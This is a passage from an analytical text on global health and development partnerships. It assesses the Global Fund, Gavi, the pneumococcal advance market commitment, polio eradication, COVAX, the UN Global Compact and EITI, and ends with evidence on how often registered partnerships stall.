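| Board | 28 seats: five donor governments, five recipient governments, nine independent members, a non-voting chief executive, and one seat each for WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank, the Gates Foundation, vaccine makers in rich countries, vaccine makers in developing countries, research institutes and civil society | 20 votes: ten for donors, including one for companies and one for foundations, and ten for recipients, including three for charities and affected communities |
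| Who applies | Governments of countries below an income limit | A national committee of officials, charities, patients' groups and others |
| Who buys | Mostly UNICEF | Countries, which can use the Fund's pooled purchasing |
| Replenishment | Every five years | Every three years |

A Global Fund decision needs a two-thirds majority in each half of the board, so donors can't outvote the recipients, though they can give less at the next replenishment. Andonova and colleagues report that the public sector is the main funder of financing partnerships, while business, finance and civil society also hold decision-making seats in those that work on health.

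The Global Fund tells each country how much it can apply for, based on its income and how badly AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria affect it. A national committee writes a request, independent experts review it, and the board approves the grant. A ministry or charity then spends the money, and a local firm hired by the Fund checks the records. Gavi also uses independent reviewers. The poorest countries pay about 20 cents a dose towards their vaccines, and the amount rises with national income until the country pays the full price.

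Pooled buying lowers prices because manufacturers that expect large orders for several years can build larger plants, and competitors have a reason to enter the market. For example, the pentavalent vaccine, which protects against five diseases, including diphtheria and hepatitis B, had one supplier in 2001 and cost about $3.50 a dose. By 2016 six suppliers were competing, and UNICEF's tender that year brought the average price down to 84 cents.

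### Lives saved, compared with what?

According to *Global Fund Report Shows Countries Fought to Protect Essential Health Services* (2026), the Global Fund partnership has helped save 72 million lives since 2002. The Fund estimates this by comparing actual deaths with a model of what would have happened without prevention and treatment. It counts the results of whole national programmes, whoever paid for them. South Africa, for example, pays for most of its own HIV treatment. The total therefore estimates what governments and all their donors achieved together, and it can't show what would have happened without the Fund.

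Independent evaluators had the same difficulty when they reviewed the Fund's first five years. They found that services had grown quickly, but several donors were usually paying for them at once, so they assessed the donors' collective impact without isolating the Fund's share.

Governments may also spend less of their own money when donors pay. In 2010, Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated that each dollar of health aid to governments reduced their own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14. Two years later, Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid reanalysed the data and found the result did not hold once they removed questionable figures.

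The evidence for Gavi is somewhat better, because its income limit creates a comparison group. Pascal Jaupart, Lizzie Dipple and Stefan Dercon (2019) compared changes in eligible countries with changes in other low- and middle-income countries. They estimated that Gavi raised coverage of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine by about 12 percentage points and of the measles vaccine by about 9, and that it reduced child mortality. Eligible countries were poorer, though, and received other kinds of aid over the same years, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

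Even countable products can be miscounted. Gavi used to pay governments $20 for each additional child they reported as vaccinated, which gave them an incentive to overstate the number. Stephen Lim and colleagues (2008) checked these reports against household surveys. Governments had reported 13.9 million additional children, but the survey-based estimate was about 7.4 million. Gavi had paid out about $290 million, nearly twice what the survey figures would have justified.

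### The advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccine

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. A vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, but manufacturers had little reason to build factories to supply children in countries whose governments could pay only a few dollars a dose. In 2007 five governments (Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia and Norway) and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to change this, through a scheme that began operating in 2009. The World Bank guaranteed the donors' payments, so manufacturers did not have to worry that a new government would break the promise.

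The donors wanted 200 million doses a year. A firm that promised to supply a share of this for ten years could earn the same share of the $1.5 billion. Gavi and the recipient countries paid up to $3.50 a dose, and the donor fund paid another $3.50 for each early dose until the firm had received its share of the money.

In 2010 Pfizer and GSK each promised 30 million doses a year. If Gavi bought them all at the maximum price, each contract would work as follows.

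| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the target | 30 million ÷ 200 million | 15% |
| Share of the donor fund | 15% × $1.5 billion | $225 million |
| Doses that earn the top-up | $225 million ÷ $3.50 | 64.3 million |
| Income from those doses | 64.3 million × $7 | $450 million |
| Income from the other 235.7 million doses | 235.7 million × $3.50 | $825 million |
| Total income over ten years | $450 million + $825 million | $1.275 billion |
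| Average price per dose | $1.275 billion ÷ 300 million | $4.25 |

Without the top-up, the firm would have earned $1.05 billion. It received the extra $225 million early, when it had to pay for new production lines, and in return it accepted a low price for the remaining years. Gavi guaranteed to buy only a small part of the promised doses, so the firms still carried much of the risk that demand would be low.

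Pfizer and GSK later raised their promises to more than 70 million doses a year each. The Serum Institute of India joined in 2020 with a promise of 10 million. When the scheme closed to new offers that year, suppliers had promised about 1.65 billion doses over the life of their contracts. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder (2020) put the number of children vaccinated at more than 150 million. At three doses each, that is at least 450 million doses. They cite an estimate of 700,000 lives saved.

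Critics thought the price was too high. The two firms' new vaccines were nearly finished when the scheme began, so the money was not paying for an invention. Outsiders also didn't know what a dose cost to make. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, campaigned for $5 per child, or about $1.67 a dose, instead of $10.50 per child, or $3.50 a dose. The Serum Institute charged $2 a dose when it entered the market.

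Supporters replied that the US price was around $100 a dose and that the firms had to build new capacity. Kremer and colleagues found that coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the global average about five years faster for this vaccine than for the one against rotavirus, which had no such scheme. This is only one comparison, and Kremer helped invent advance market commitments.

The scheme was probably good value by the usual standards of health spending. Even if the whole $1.5 billion is added to $3.50 for each of the 450 million doses, it cost about $4,400 per life saved, excluding delivery. But donors may still have paid more than they needed to. The Serum Institute's price doesn't prove that they did, because it came ten years later, when the technology was better understood. Donors could have settled more of the argument by requiring the firms to show their production costs to an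 independent auditor before agreeing on the price.

### Ten product development partnerships

For some diseases, no product was close to finished. Sleeping sickness kills people in some of the poorest parts of Africa. Until the 2000s, the standard drug for its late stage was melarsoprol, an arsenic compound that killed about one in twenty patients who took it. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit product development partnership, first showed that a combination of two existing drugs was safer. It then developed fexinidazole, a pill taken once a day for ten days. The European Medicines Agency gave fexinidazole a positive opinion in 2018.

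In the volume edited by Andonova and colleagues, Marcela Vieira and four co-authors examine ten of these partnerships. Most raise money, choose the most promising candidates, and arrange for universities and companies to do the research and trials, doing little laboratory work themselves. Vieira and her co-authors list nearly 60 products that the ten have brought into use. About two-fifths of these are tests and equipment from one organisation, the Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics. The list comes from the partnerships' own websites, and nobody has verified it independently. It also mixes entirely new drugs with new versions or combinations of old ones.

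The Meningitis Vaccine Project shows the advantage of agreeing on a price first. African governments wanted to pay less than 50 cents a dose, so the partners planned the research and manufacturing around that limit. The vaccine sold at the target price, and meningitis cases fell steeply in the countries that used it.

Companies contribute because they lose almost nothing. A firm that shares a compound with a malaria project gives up no profitable market, and it may gain access to patient samples, trial results or a grant that covers its early costs. In return, the partnership usually asks for a low price on the resulting drug in poor countries. Vieira and her co-authors expect collaboration to be much harder where the first firm to succeed could make a large profit, and such partnerships have rarely spread beyond neglected diseases.

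Some of the same researchers also compared the costs of developing 16 new drugs at a separate group of non-commercial organisations with commercial estimates. A simple new drug cost $52 million to develop, compared with $46 million commercially, and a complex one cost $54 million, compared with $59 million. Development times were also similar. The sample is too small for a statistical test, and the figures exclude overheads and the cost of capital. The results suggest that non-profit development isn't obviously wasteful, but they don't establish that it is as efficient as commercial development.

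Funding is a persistent weakness. The Gates Foundation supplied 52% of the money that product development partnerships received for neglected diseases between 2007 and 2018. In 2018 it set up its own research institute to work on several of the same diseases.

### Polio: a partnership that outlasts its deadlines

In 1988 governments at the World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting, called for eradicating polio by 2000. There were then about 350,000 cases a year. WHO, UNICEF, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the service club Rotary International led the work, and the Gates Foundation and Gavi joined later. By 2000 the partners had cut cases by 99%, but they missed the eradication deadline that year and later ones in 2005, 2008, 2015 and 2018. Early estimates put the cost at no more than $250 million, but the partners had spent $17.3 billion by 2020.

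Wild poliovirus type 1, the one wild type still in circulation, is endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Recent progress has been uneven, as the WHO figures in ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026) show.

| Confirmed wild polio cases | Afghanistan | Pakistan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25 | 74 | 99 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 | 52 |
| 2026, to 25 October | 42 | 7 | 49 |

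Pakistan's count had risen to 12 by 4 December, according to Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026). The total for 2026 is therefore at least 54, more than in all of 2025.

Most of the remaining obstacles are outside the partners' control. The Taliban have suspended house-to-house vaccination in Afghanistan since October 2024, so many parents must take their children to a vaccination site. *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed* (Memish and Ahmed, 2026) describes a father who travelled for an hour to a hospital in Kandahar. In Pakistan, militants have shot vaccinators and the police who guard them. Several other countries have outbreaks of variant polioviruses, which can develop from the weakened virus in the oral vaccine when too few children are immune.

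Mara Pillinger studied why the partnership has lasted, in another chapter of the volume edited by Andonova and colleagues. The main partners make decisions together at several levels, which is slow, but partners who lose an argument have been heard and tend to stay. None of the five main partners she studied had a commercial interest in the outcome. Since 2010, a board of outside experts has also published blunt criticism of the programme, which has pushed the partners to change how they work.

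The goal also discourages partners from leaving. If they stop at 99%, cases could return to tens of thousands a year, and much of the earlier spending would be wasted. This is a reasonable argument for continuing, but partners could make it after every missed deadline, however poor their chances of success.

Pillinger's evidence comes from 25 interviews, mostly with current and former staff of the main partners, who may overrate their own cooperation. She also reports that the partners' close cooperation left out national officials and communities, many of whom wondered why outsiders cared so much about polio when far more children were dying of diarrhoea and pneumonia. One field worker admitted to thanking visitors from headquarters for their advice and then ignoring it. Parents' resistance eventually forced a change, and health workers paid by the initiative now spend at least half their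 time on other services, such as routine vaccinations and bed nets.

Critics would prefer to keep polio under control and spend more on other diseases, but control also requires vaccination campaigns, which would have no end date. The disagreement is mainly about whether the partners can reach the last unvaccinated children. If they can, a few more years of high spending are worth it. But even a durable partnership won't eradicate the disease if the Taliban and Pakistani militants continue to prevent access.

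### COVAX and the competition for vaccines

Gavi, WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, set up COVAX in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world. Richer countries were to pay for their own doses, and donors were to pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. The organisers hoped that pooling orders would spread the risk that some vaccines would fail and keep countries from bidding against each other.

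COVAX also allowed members to sign their own contracts with manufacturers. For a rich government, COVAX was useful insurance, but a direct contract promised more doses sooner. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union began signing such contracts in mid-2020, while COVAX was still raising money. Rich countries soon reserved well over half of the early supply, and COVAX had to wait behind them. It also relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, whose exports largely stopped in March 2021 when infections surged in India.

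| Date | COVAX doses planned | COVAX doses delivered |
|---|---|---|
| End of May 2021 | 237 million of the AstraZeneca vaccine | About 80 million of all vaccines |
| End of 2021 | 2 billion at launch, cut to about 1.4 billion in September 2021 | Less than 1 billion; the billionth arrived in mid-January 2022 |
| End of 2023, when COVAX closed | No comparable target | Nearly 2 billion |

COVAX delivered about as many doses as it had planned, but two years late. Some of the surplus vaccine that rich countries donated was close to its expiry date. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly for this reason.

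Gavi credits COVAX with preventing about 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries. Many of those countries had few other ways to get vaccines, so COVAX's contribution was probably large. Earlier doses would have saved more people, since many had already caught the virus by 2022. A rule against members signing separate contracts might not have helped, because rich governments could have refused to join. COVAX would have had a better chance of getting doses early if donors had given it enough cash in early 2020 to sign contracts when rich countries did.

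### The funding cuts of 2025 and 2026

The Global Fund asked donors for $18 billion at its replenishment in November 2025. It eventually received pledges of $12.64 billion, according to allAfrica's *Global Fund Board Welcomes Final Eighth Replenishment Outcome of U.S.$12.64 Billion*. That was 70% of the target and about a fifth less than in the previous round. Human Rights Watch's *Donor Nation Cuts to Global Health Financing Affect Millions* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading donors reduced their pledges.

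The United States cut its pledge to the Global Fund from $6 billion to $4.6 billion, which is still 36% of the total. If it paid only half of its new pledge, the Fund would lose $2.3 billion. France cut its pledge from €1.6 billion to €660 million, as allAfrica's *France Cuts Funding for Global Fund to Fight Aids, TB and Malaria* reports.

A donor can increase its total pledge while giving less each year. Antena 3's *Sănătatea globală, abandonată pe rând de marii donatori* reports that the Netherlands raised its contribution from €180 million to €195.2 million. The new pledge covers four years and the old one covered three, so the annual amount fell from €60 million to €48.8 million, or by almost a fifth.

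The Fund's board has approved $10.78 billion in country allocations for 2027–2029, down from about $13.1 billion in the previous cycle. The Fund plans to concentrate on the poorest countries with the most disease and to move others off its support sooner. Ibrahim's *The Global Fund at a Crossroads* calls the replenishment substantial but too small to maintain the current approach. Other donors can't easily fill the gap, since the Fund provides nearly two-thirds of international money for tuberculosis and more than half for malaria.

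Services have held up so far. Cullinan (2026), in *Despite Funding Cuts, Global Fund Sustains Progress Against HIV, TB And Malaria*, reports that supported countries put more than a million additional people on HIV treatment. But the smaller allocations don't take effect until 2027, so these results can't show how those allocations will affect services.

The polio initiative faced a 30% budget cut in 2026 and a shortfall of $1.7 billion up to 2029, according to The National's *Polio funding cuts and war threaten 40-year effort to wipe out disease* (2025). Health partnerships share many large donors, so one government's policy change can hurt several of them at once.

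Gavi's replenishment in June 2025 raised a little over $9 billion towards a budget of $11.9 billion for 2026–2030. The United States announced that it would stop contributing. Gavi's chief executive told Webster (2026), in *Call for Gulf to fill US void in support for childhood vaccines*, that the country had covered 13% of Gavi's costs and that its withdrawal meant a loss of about $1.58 billion over five years. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., objected to a vaccine preservative that he linked to autism. Studies show no such link (Semafor, *US aid cuts threaten global malaria fight*, 2026).

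In July 2026 Gavi welcomed a US decision to release $600 million that Congress had approved for 2025 and 2026. The money came with conditions. *US says it will not fund WHO through Gavi* (Turan, 2026) reports that Gavi agreed to work towards replacing vaccines that contain a disputed mercury-based preservative, and that the United States said none of its money could go to WHO through Gavi. Pink's *SAD deblokirale 600 miliona dolara za savez Gavi* adds that the United States plans to take back its board seat and will tie future support to measurable results.

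The preservative lets health workers vaccinate several children from one vial without contamination. Vaccines without it often come in single-dose vials, which cost more and take up more space in refrigerators. Gavi has therefore regained a donor on terms that may raise the cost of each vaccination, and it still has less money than it planned for.

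## The record in development bodies

Vaccine makers that work with Gavi earn money on every dose, but many development partnerships have no product to buy and can offer their partners little except a better reputation. The UN Global Compact, for example, asks companies to treat workers better, and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) asks governments to publish what they earn from oil.

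### The UN Global Compact

The UN launched the Compact in 2000 with nine principles, two on human rights, four on labour and three on the environment. It added a tenth, against corruption, in 2004. All ten draw on texts that governments had already accepted, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The principles set no targets. For example, one says that companies should promote greater environmental responsibility, but it gives no amount or date.

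To join the UN Global Compact, a company has its chief executive sign a letter of support. It must then publish an annual report, called a Communication on Progress, that restates its support and describes what it has done. Berliner and Prakash (2014) point out in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?* that the Compact does not verify these reports. Members of the public can complain about serious abuses, but the Compact's website does not show the complaints or their results.

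In practice, companies lose their membership for failing to report. Under its *Delisting and Rejoining Policy* (2024), the UN Global Compact labels a company "non-communicating" if it misses the 31 July deadline, and removes it on 1 January if it still has not reported by 31 December. Until 2009, a new member could go four years without reporting.

The Compact first removed companies in January 2008, when it delisted 394, according to CSRwire. The total reached 1,005 by October 2009, according to Ecotextile News' *1,000 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008*, and 3,123 by 2012, according to TriplePundit. The Compact announced 99 removals for the first half of 2013 (UN Global Compact, 2013) and 657 for all of 2014 (UN Global Compact, 2015). By August 2024, the UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* listed 16,095 names, including some that are not businesses.

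These totals partly reflect changes in the rules, such as a one-year reprieve before 2012, and they reveal little about conduct.

### Members and non-members in the United States

Berliner and Prakash followed 2,950 publicly traded US firms from 2000 to 2010, only 42 of which belonged to the Compact. They used analysts' yearly ratings of whether each firm had certain "strengths" and "concerns" on the environment and human rights. Strengths included recycling programmes and human rights policies, while concerns included hazardous waste, substantial emissions and recent controversies over labour in the supply chain.

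Berliner and Prakash treat the strengths as cheap, fairly superficial steps and the concerns as problems that are expensive to fix. They cite another study, which found that the environmental concerns matched firms' past and future pollution but the strengths did not.

Firms that join may already differ from other firms, so the researchers compared how members' ratings changed after joining with how non-members' ratings changed over the same years. Members gained about 1.1 more strengths than non-members, but also about 0.5 more concerns. When they compared members only with firms of similar size, profits and industry, the difference in strengths shrank by about two-fifths and the difference in concerns by half. Both differences remained statistically significant.

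Recorded concerns can increase without conduct getting worse, because a famous firm that advertises its principles may attract more scrutiny, and analysts may then find more problems. Berliner and Prakash tested for this and got a similar result, but that test could not control for fixed differences between firms. The sample of members was also small and included only large American companies. The study is fairly good evidence that membership did not reduce these firms' serious problems, and weaker evidence that it added to them.

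Berliner and Prakash blame the lack of monitoring and enforcement. In support, they cite an early paper by Vidovic and colleagues, which found that members of Responsible Care polluted less than other firms once outside auditors had to certify them. The same researchers' 2019 study did not confirm this, so adding auditors to the Compact might change little.

### More favourable studies and the Compact's defence

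The Compact does better in studies that look at policies and openness. Berliner and Prakash describe one study of the world's 2,000 largest companies, in which members were more likely to have human rights policies. Another study of 20 car makers and utilities found that members were more likely to report under a common international standard. A third, of the 100 largest companies on the Johannesburg stock exchange, found no effect on how firms checked for human rights risks. None of the three accounted for the possibility that the firms that joined already behaved differently.

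Thrall (2021) found that when campaigners publicly accuse firms of human rights abuses, Compact members are significantly more likely than other firms to respond openly. Thrall argues that members borrow legitimacy from the UN, which makes an open answer less damaging to their reputation. This openness helps victims and journalists, who can do more with an answer than with silence. The finding is compatible with the American study, because a firm can discuss its problems openly without solving them.

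The Compact's leaders had answered this kind of criticism before Berliner and Prakash published. John Ruggie, who helped design the Compact, described it in 2002 as a learning forum where companies would share examples and good practice would drive out bad. Georg Kell, then its executive director, said in 2010 that the Compact kept its entry barrier low so that firms with serious problems could learn from others.

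This is a fair answer to the complaint that the Compact admits bad companies, since a knowledge partnership may need them. But it implies that members should improve after they join, and the American study found no improvement in the areas that cost most to fix. Berliner and Prakash still recommend building on the Compact, and they warn that strict monitoring is expensive and may keep firms from joining.

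### How countries join EITI and lose their standing

EITI grew out of the Johannesburg summit and had 57 implementing countries in 2023, according to Kaieteur News (2023). A government that wants to join must commit to the initiative and set up a national group with companies and civil society. The group agrees on a work plan and endorses the application. EITI aims to decide on the application within eight weeks. The country then has 18 months to publish its first data on payments and faces its first assessment, called validation, within two and a half years. The country pays for its own reporting, often with help from donors, and contributes $10,000 a year to the international organisation.

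Validation covers much more than whether companies' payments match the government's receipts. Under the rules as revised in May 2025 (EITI, 2025), assessors score each requirement from 0 to 100, then average the scores within each of three areas: stakeholder engagement, transparency, and outcomes. The overall score is the average of the three area scores, plus up to three points for effectiveness and sustainability. A country with area scores of 82, 72 and 92 would average 82 and could reach 85.

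| Overall score | What happens next |
|---|---|
| 80 or more | Next validation in four to five years |
| 65–79 | Next validation in three to four years |
| 50–64 | Next validation in two to four years |
| Below 50 | Temporary suspension, with the next validation in two to three years |

The board also suspends a country with a passing total if it scores poorly on the participation of government, companies or civil society. Cameroon scored 53 overall, but the board suspended it in February 2024, mainly over restrictions on civil society. Camer.be's *Cameroun* reports that in October 2026 the government was still asking the board to lift the suspension.

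The board also suspends countries that publish their data late. This worked quickly in Guyana, which the board suspended in February 2023. The president promised to hold those responsible to account, and the missing report appeared on 30 June. EITI then lifted the suspension, as OilNOW's *EITI lifts Guyana’s suspension; publishes country’s 2020 report* (2023) recounts.

Suspension did not work in Ethiopia, which the EITI board suspended in July 2022 for a late report. The national group stopped meeting, and the government lost interest during a domestic conflict. Under the rules, a country suspended for late data for more than a year should be delisted, which ends its membership. But three years later, the board only took Ethiopia off the validation schedule "for the time being" (EITI, 2025). The board has more discretion when conflict is the cause, which may explain why it did not delist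 Ethiopia.

The board took a harder line with Nigeria in 2026. Addeh (2026), in *Nigeria Risks EITI Sanction as Board Declines 12-month Validation Extension Request*, reports that Nigeria asked for another year because a budget shortage had delayed its report. The board refused because it did not consider this an exceptional circumstance.

Suspension puts no pressure on a government that no longer wants to be a member. Burkina Faso, which joined EITI in 2009, announced in December 2026 that it would leave and have a new national body monitor its extractive industry, according to Africanews' *Burkina Faso withdraws from global extractive transparency initiative* (2026). That body will report to the national authorities, whereas EITI gives companies and civil society a formal role in oversight.

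### Does membership reassure lenders?

If EITI makes a government manage its oil money better, lenders should see its bonds as less risky. Fraser and Carbonnier, in *Effectiveness of Transnational Partnership Regimes in Long-Term Resource Revenue Management*, tested this with data from 28 member countries with publicly traded government bonds. They checked whether the price of a country's debt tended to change after it became a candidate, gained full status, or faced suspension. They found no significant relationship across the group or in individual countries. Accounting for debt, corruption and dependence on natural resources did not change the result.

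They also looked for unusual price movements around the date when a country announced its candidacy. The response was positive in seven of 12 countries, negative in four and not significant in one. The test counted any movement of more than one standard deviation from the expected return as abnormal. That threshold is lenient, since normally distributed returns pass it about a third of the time by chance.

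Two case studies suggest why investors might have had doubts. In Indonesia, tax officials needed a company's permission to release its figures, and several companies refused. In Senegal, 6 of 13 oil and gas companies and 5 of 25 mining companies did not submit figures for the first report. Few of the others submitted audited figures, and the people comparing the figures could not reach a reliable conclusion. Investors may also have already taken Senegal's plans into account, because it announced them a year before it applied.

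Bond prices measure EITI's effect only indirectly. Investors may care more about growth or a coming election, and corruption could fall without making a government much more likely to repay its debts. Fraser (2022), in *Worth its weight in gold*, used a different method and found that announcing candidacy or compliance changed borrowing costs in some cases. Fraser still concluded that membership alone was not enough to convince investors.

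Research on broader outcomes is also divided. *Transparency is not a panacea for the resource curse, new study finds* (2016) reports that the first 16 EITI-compliant countries did no better on most measures of governance and development than other countries or than they had done before. *Does transparency pay?* covers 71 resource-rich countries from 1995 to 2019 and reports that EITI reduced the harm that dependence on natural resources does to a country's financial sector. Governments choose whether to join, so any improvement afterwards may come from other reforms they were already planning.

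### Why the United States left

The United States announced in 2011 that it would join EITI and became a candidate in March 2014. It withdrew as an implementing country in November 2017 but remained a supporting country, a status for governments that give EITI money or political support. In the withdrawal letter, *US Department of the Interior statement to the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative*, Gould (2017) pointed to American progress since 2011 but argued, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching government* (2017), that EITI did not fully account for US law. WGBH (2017) reports that officials had earlier named the Trade Secrets Act and tax reporting laws as obstacles.

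The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Statement on U.S. Government Withdrawal from EITI* denies that any legal obstacle existed. US law limits what tax officials can publish about a company, but the company can publish its own taxes, as Kosmos Energy did. Few of the 44 companies that EITI expected to report their taxes did so in the first US report. EITI (2017) also noted that most companies had declined, although the national group had designed a simple procedure for them.

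American oil companies had said they would publish their taxes only if the law required it. Section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set that requirement for oil, gas and mining companies listed on US stock exchanges, but it needed a rule to apply it. The oil companies' trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, lobbied against the rule. Congress overturned it in early 2017, and the United States left EITI nine months later.

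The association said it preferred EITI because the initiative treats listed and private companies alike. Its concern about losing business to rivals is reasonable, but the voluntary route depended on companies agreeing to report, and most had refused. The legal explanation therefore covers what the government could do alone but not the companies' decision to refuse. The government did publish detailed figures on royalties and other revenues it collected from companies in 2013, 2014 and 2015.

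### What a disclosure law adds

Congress had overturned the rule but not Section 1504, so the US stock market regulator wrote a narrower rule in 2020, and the first reports came due in 2024. The European Union and Canada had adopted similar laws in 2013 and 2014. Canada can fine a company up to C$250,000 for each day it breaks the law.

These laws and EITI work better together. The laws apply by company and EITI by country, so a Canadian mining firm has to report what it pays even in a country that has never joined EITI or has left. But a private or state-owned competitor from elsewhere may have no such duty. The laws also produce only the company's figures, whereas EITI compares them with the government's and gives local groups a forum in which to ask questions.

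The economist Thomas Rauter (2020) compared companies that had to disclose their payments to host governments with competitors that did not. The disclosing companies increased their payments, which suggests that some had been paying less than they could defend in public. They also invested less and won fewer licences than their competitors, so a law that covers only some firms doesn't remove the competitive loss in the participation condition. The study does not show what governments did with the extra money.

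### When disclosure changes behaviour

Disclosure seems to work best when a reader can use it to challenge someone. A tax official who sees that one mine pays much less than a similar mine nearby can ask the company why. A Compact report gives readers little to ask about when it describes a company's recycling policy, because it need not show how much waste the company produces.

Companies must also face a penalty for not reporting. Canadian firms risk a fine, while American firms that did not disclose their taxes to EITI faced no penalty. The companies that decline to report are often those with the most to hide, so a report that covers 90% of companies can still miss most of the problem.

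Finally, the reader needs the power to act. A journalist can embarrass a company, but only a tax authority can collect what it owes, and a government can restrict both. EITI's rule on civil society is therefore more important than it looks. Founders of a disclosure partnership should ask at the start who will use each figure and what that person could do with it, because a figure probably isn't worth collecting if they can't name anyone who would use it.

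### A water partnership with paid staff

Partnerships that deliver a service depend less on how readers use a report, because residents can see, for example, whether a tap works. The political scientists Marianne Beisheim and Sabine Campe (2012) compared transnational water partnerships and found that institutional design helped explain how well the partnerships performed. Having a formal organisation mattered more for partnerships that deliver services than for those that share knowledge.

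Water and Sanitation for the Urban Poor is one of the more formal partnerships. Its founders, including the charity WaterAid, Unilever, Thames Water and Cranfield University, set it up in 2005 as a non-profit company under British law. Its staff help city utilities in Africa and South Asia supply poor neighbourhoods through household connections or shared water points where residents pay for what they use.

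The utility collects the payments, so it has a reason to keep the water running after the project ends. This arrangement works only if residents can afford a price that covers the utility's costs or the city makes up the difference. A tap that still works after five years is therefore stronger evidence of success than one that works on opening day.

### Rivalry over funds: End Violence

The Global Partnership to End Violence Against Children brought together governments, UN agencies, charities and companies. The UN Secretary-General launched it in July 2016, and UNICEF hosted its secretariat. The partnership recruited "pathfinding" countries, whose governments promised national plans to reduce violence. Its fund paid for projects, many of them against online sexual abuse.

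The fund made the partnership compete with its own members for money. UNICEF and the large children's charities already ran programmes on violence and raised money from many of the same donors, so a grant to the joint fund could mean a smaller grant to one of them. They had good reason to support the common campaign in public while keeping their best donors to themselves. This was harder to manage because UNICEF hosted the partnership, and so employed the staff of a body it competed with for money.

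The partnership has since closed in its original form, but its main activities continue. Its online programme now runs separately as Safe Online, and a new Pathfinding Global Alliance, launched around a ministerial conference in Bogotá in November 2024, has taken up the work with countries. It is unclear how much rivalry over funds contributed to the closure, since such partnerships also struggle when donors cut their budgets. The founders could have limited the rivalry by agreeing before the launch which donors the fund would approach and how much of its money could go to the partners' own programmes.

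## How many partnerships stall, and why

When End Violence closed, other bodies took over its work. Many partnerships instead stall, meaning that they still exist on paper but produce little or nothing related to their stated goals. Two large samples from UN registries give a rough idea of how often this happens.

### The 340 Johannesburg partnerships

The older sample is 340 partnerships from the registry that followed the 2002 Johannesburg summit. Researchers checked the partnerships' output after more than five years. Pattberg and Widerberg report that about 38% had little or no measurable output. Of those that did produce something, about 42% worked on matters not directly related to their public goals. A partnership that promised to install solar panels but only held conferences on energy policy would be in this group.

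| Johannesburg sample | Partnerships |
|---|---|
| Total | 340 |
| Little or no output (38%) | about 129 |
| Some output | about 211 |
| Output unrelated to the stated goals | 86 |
| Output related to the stated goals | about 125 |

The two failing groups add up to 215, but Pattberg and Widerberg give their total as 211. The gap may exist because they combined data from a 2012 book with their own calculations, or they may have mistakenly used the number of partnerships with some output, which is also 211. With either total, a little over 60% of the sample failed one test or the other.

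Few of the partnerships had the means to do much. About 30% seemed to have staff, 23% had office space, and even fewer had budget plans. Still, about 125 partnerships produced something related to their goals, though only about 102 seemed to have staff. At least 20 or so must therefore have relied on the partners' employees, unless they had staff and did not say so publicly.

The 60% figure could overstate or understate how many partnerships stall. A small partnership that worked quietly and published nothing could look inactive, while one that published a report on the right subject could meet the standard for output without helping anyone. The sample also comes from a registry that did not require proof of money or staff, so the rate is probably lower for partnerships that had to secure funding before their launch.

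### A later sample of 473

The Transform 2030 data set draws on the UN's newer registry for the Sustainable Development Goals. Its compilers downloaded the whole registry in February 2022, then left most of the entries out of the data set.

| Step | Entries left |
|---|---|
| Download the registry | 6,936 |
| Remove duplicate names | 5,799 |
| Remove entries that covered only one goal or gave no website | 2,452 |
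| Keep only cross-border partnerships between different kinds of organisation | 473 |

About 7% of the entries, or 473 partnerships, were left. Of these, 267 (56%) were active online, 104 (22%) had concluded, and 102 (22%) showed no sign of activity beyond their registry entry.

The compilers describe the 104 partnerships in the middle group both as concluded and as having shown signs of online activity before the COVID-19 pandemic. Some may have completed their work, while others may have stopped before finishing. If none finished, the share of failures would be 44% instead of 22%.

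The difference between the 22% that were silent and the 38% from Johannesburg doesn't show that partnerships have become more reliable, mainly because the compilers dropped entries without a website before they looked for activity. Suppose that 40 out of 100 partnerships do nothing, and that 20 of those 40 are the only ones without a website. Dropping those 20 leaves 80 partnerships, of which 20 are silent, so the measured rate is 25% instead of 40%. Nobody can correct for this in the real data, because the compilers removed entries without a website in the same step as those that covered a single goal.

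The two studies also measured different things. The Johannesburg researchers compared output with goals, while the newer study looked for an active website, which shows only that somebody is still posting. A partnership that held conferences instead of installing solar panels would fail the older test and pass the newer one. Few partnerships report on their results. In a pilot study of some 1,600 entries in the newer registry, only 15% had filed a progress report.

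Surveys have a similar weakness because failed partnerships are less likely to reply. This affects both the survey of award finalists and *MSPs for the SDGs* (Glass, Newig and Ruf, 2023), which emailed 4,226 initiatives in the newer registry because the registry does not separate partnerships from other pledges. Usable answers came from 192 partnerships. They can't show how many partnerships have stalled, but they are more useful for learning about those that still function. For example, the paper found that partnerships with members from several sectors may be more effective than those with members from only one, though this rests on respondents' own view of their success.

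### Money, politics and inertia

Neither registry records why partnerships stop. Wanner-Freyland and Miljand (2026), in *Make it or break it*, asked people who work in partnerships what holds them back. They collected 49 survey responses and held 28 interviews, covering 15 partnerships in all. Most of the evidence comes from four large partnerships against deforestation:

- the Amazon Sustainable Landscapes Programme, which the World Bank leads
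- the Good Growth Partnership, which the UN Development Programme leads
- the Tropical Forest Alliance, which the World Economic Forum hosts
- 1000 Landscapes for 1 Billion People, which a non-profit organisation convened.

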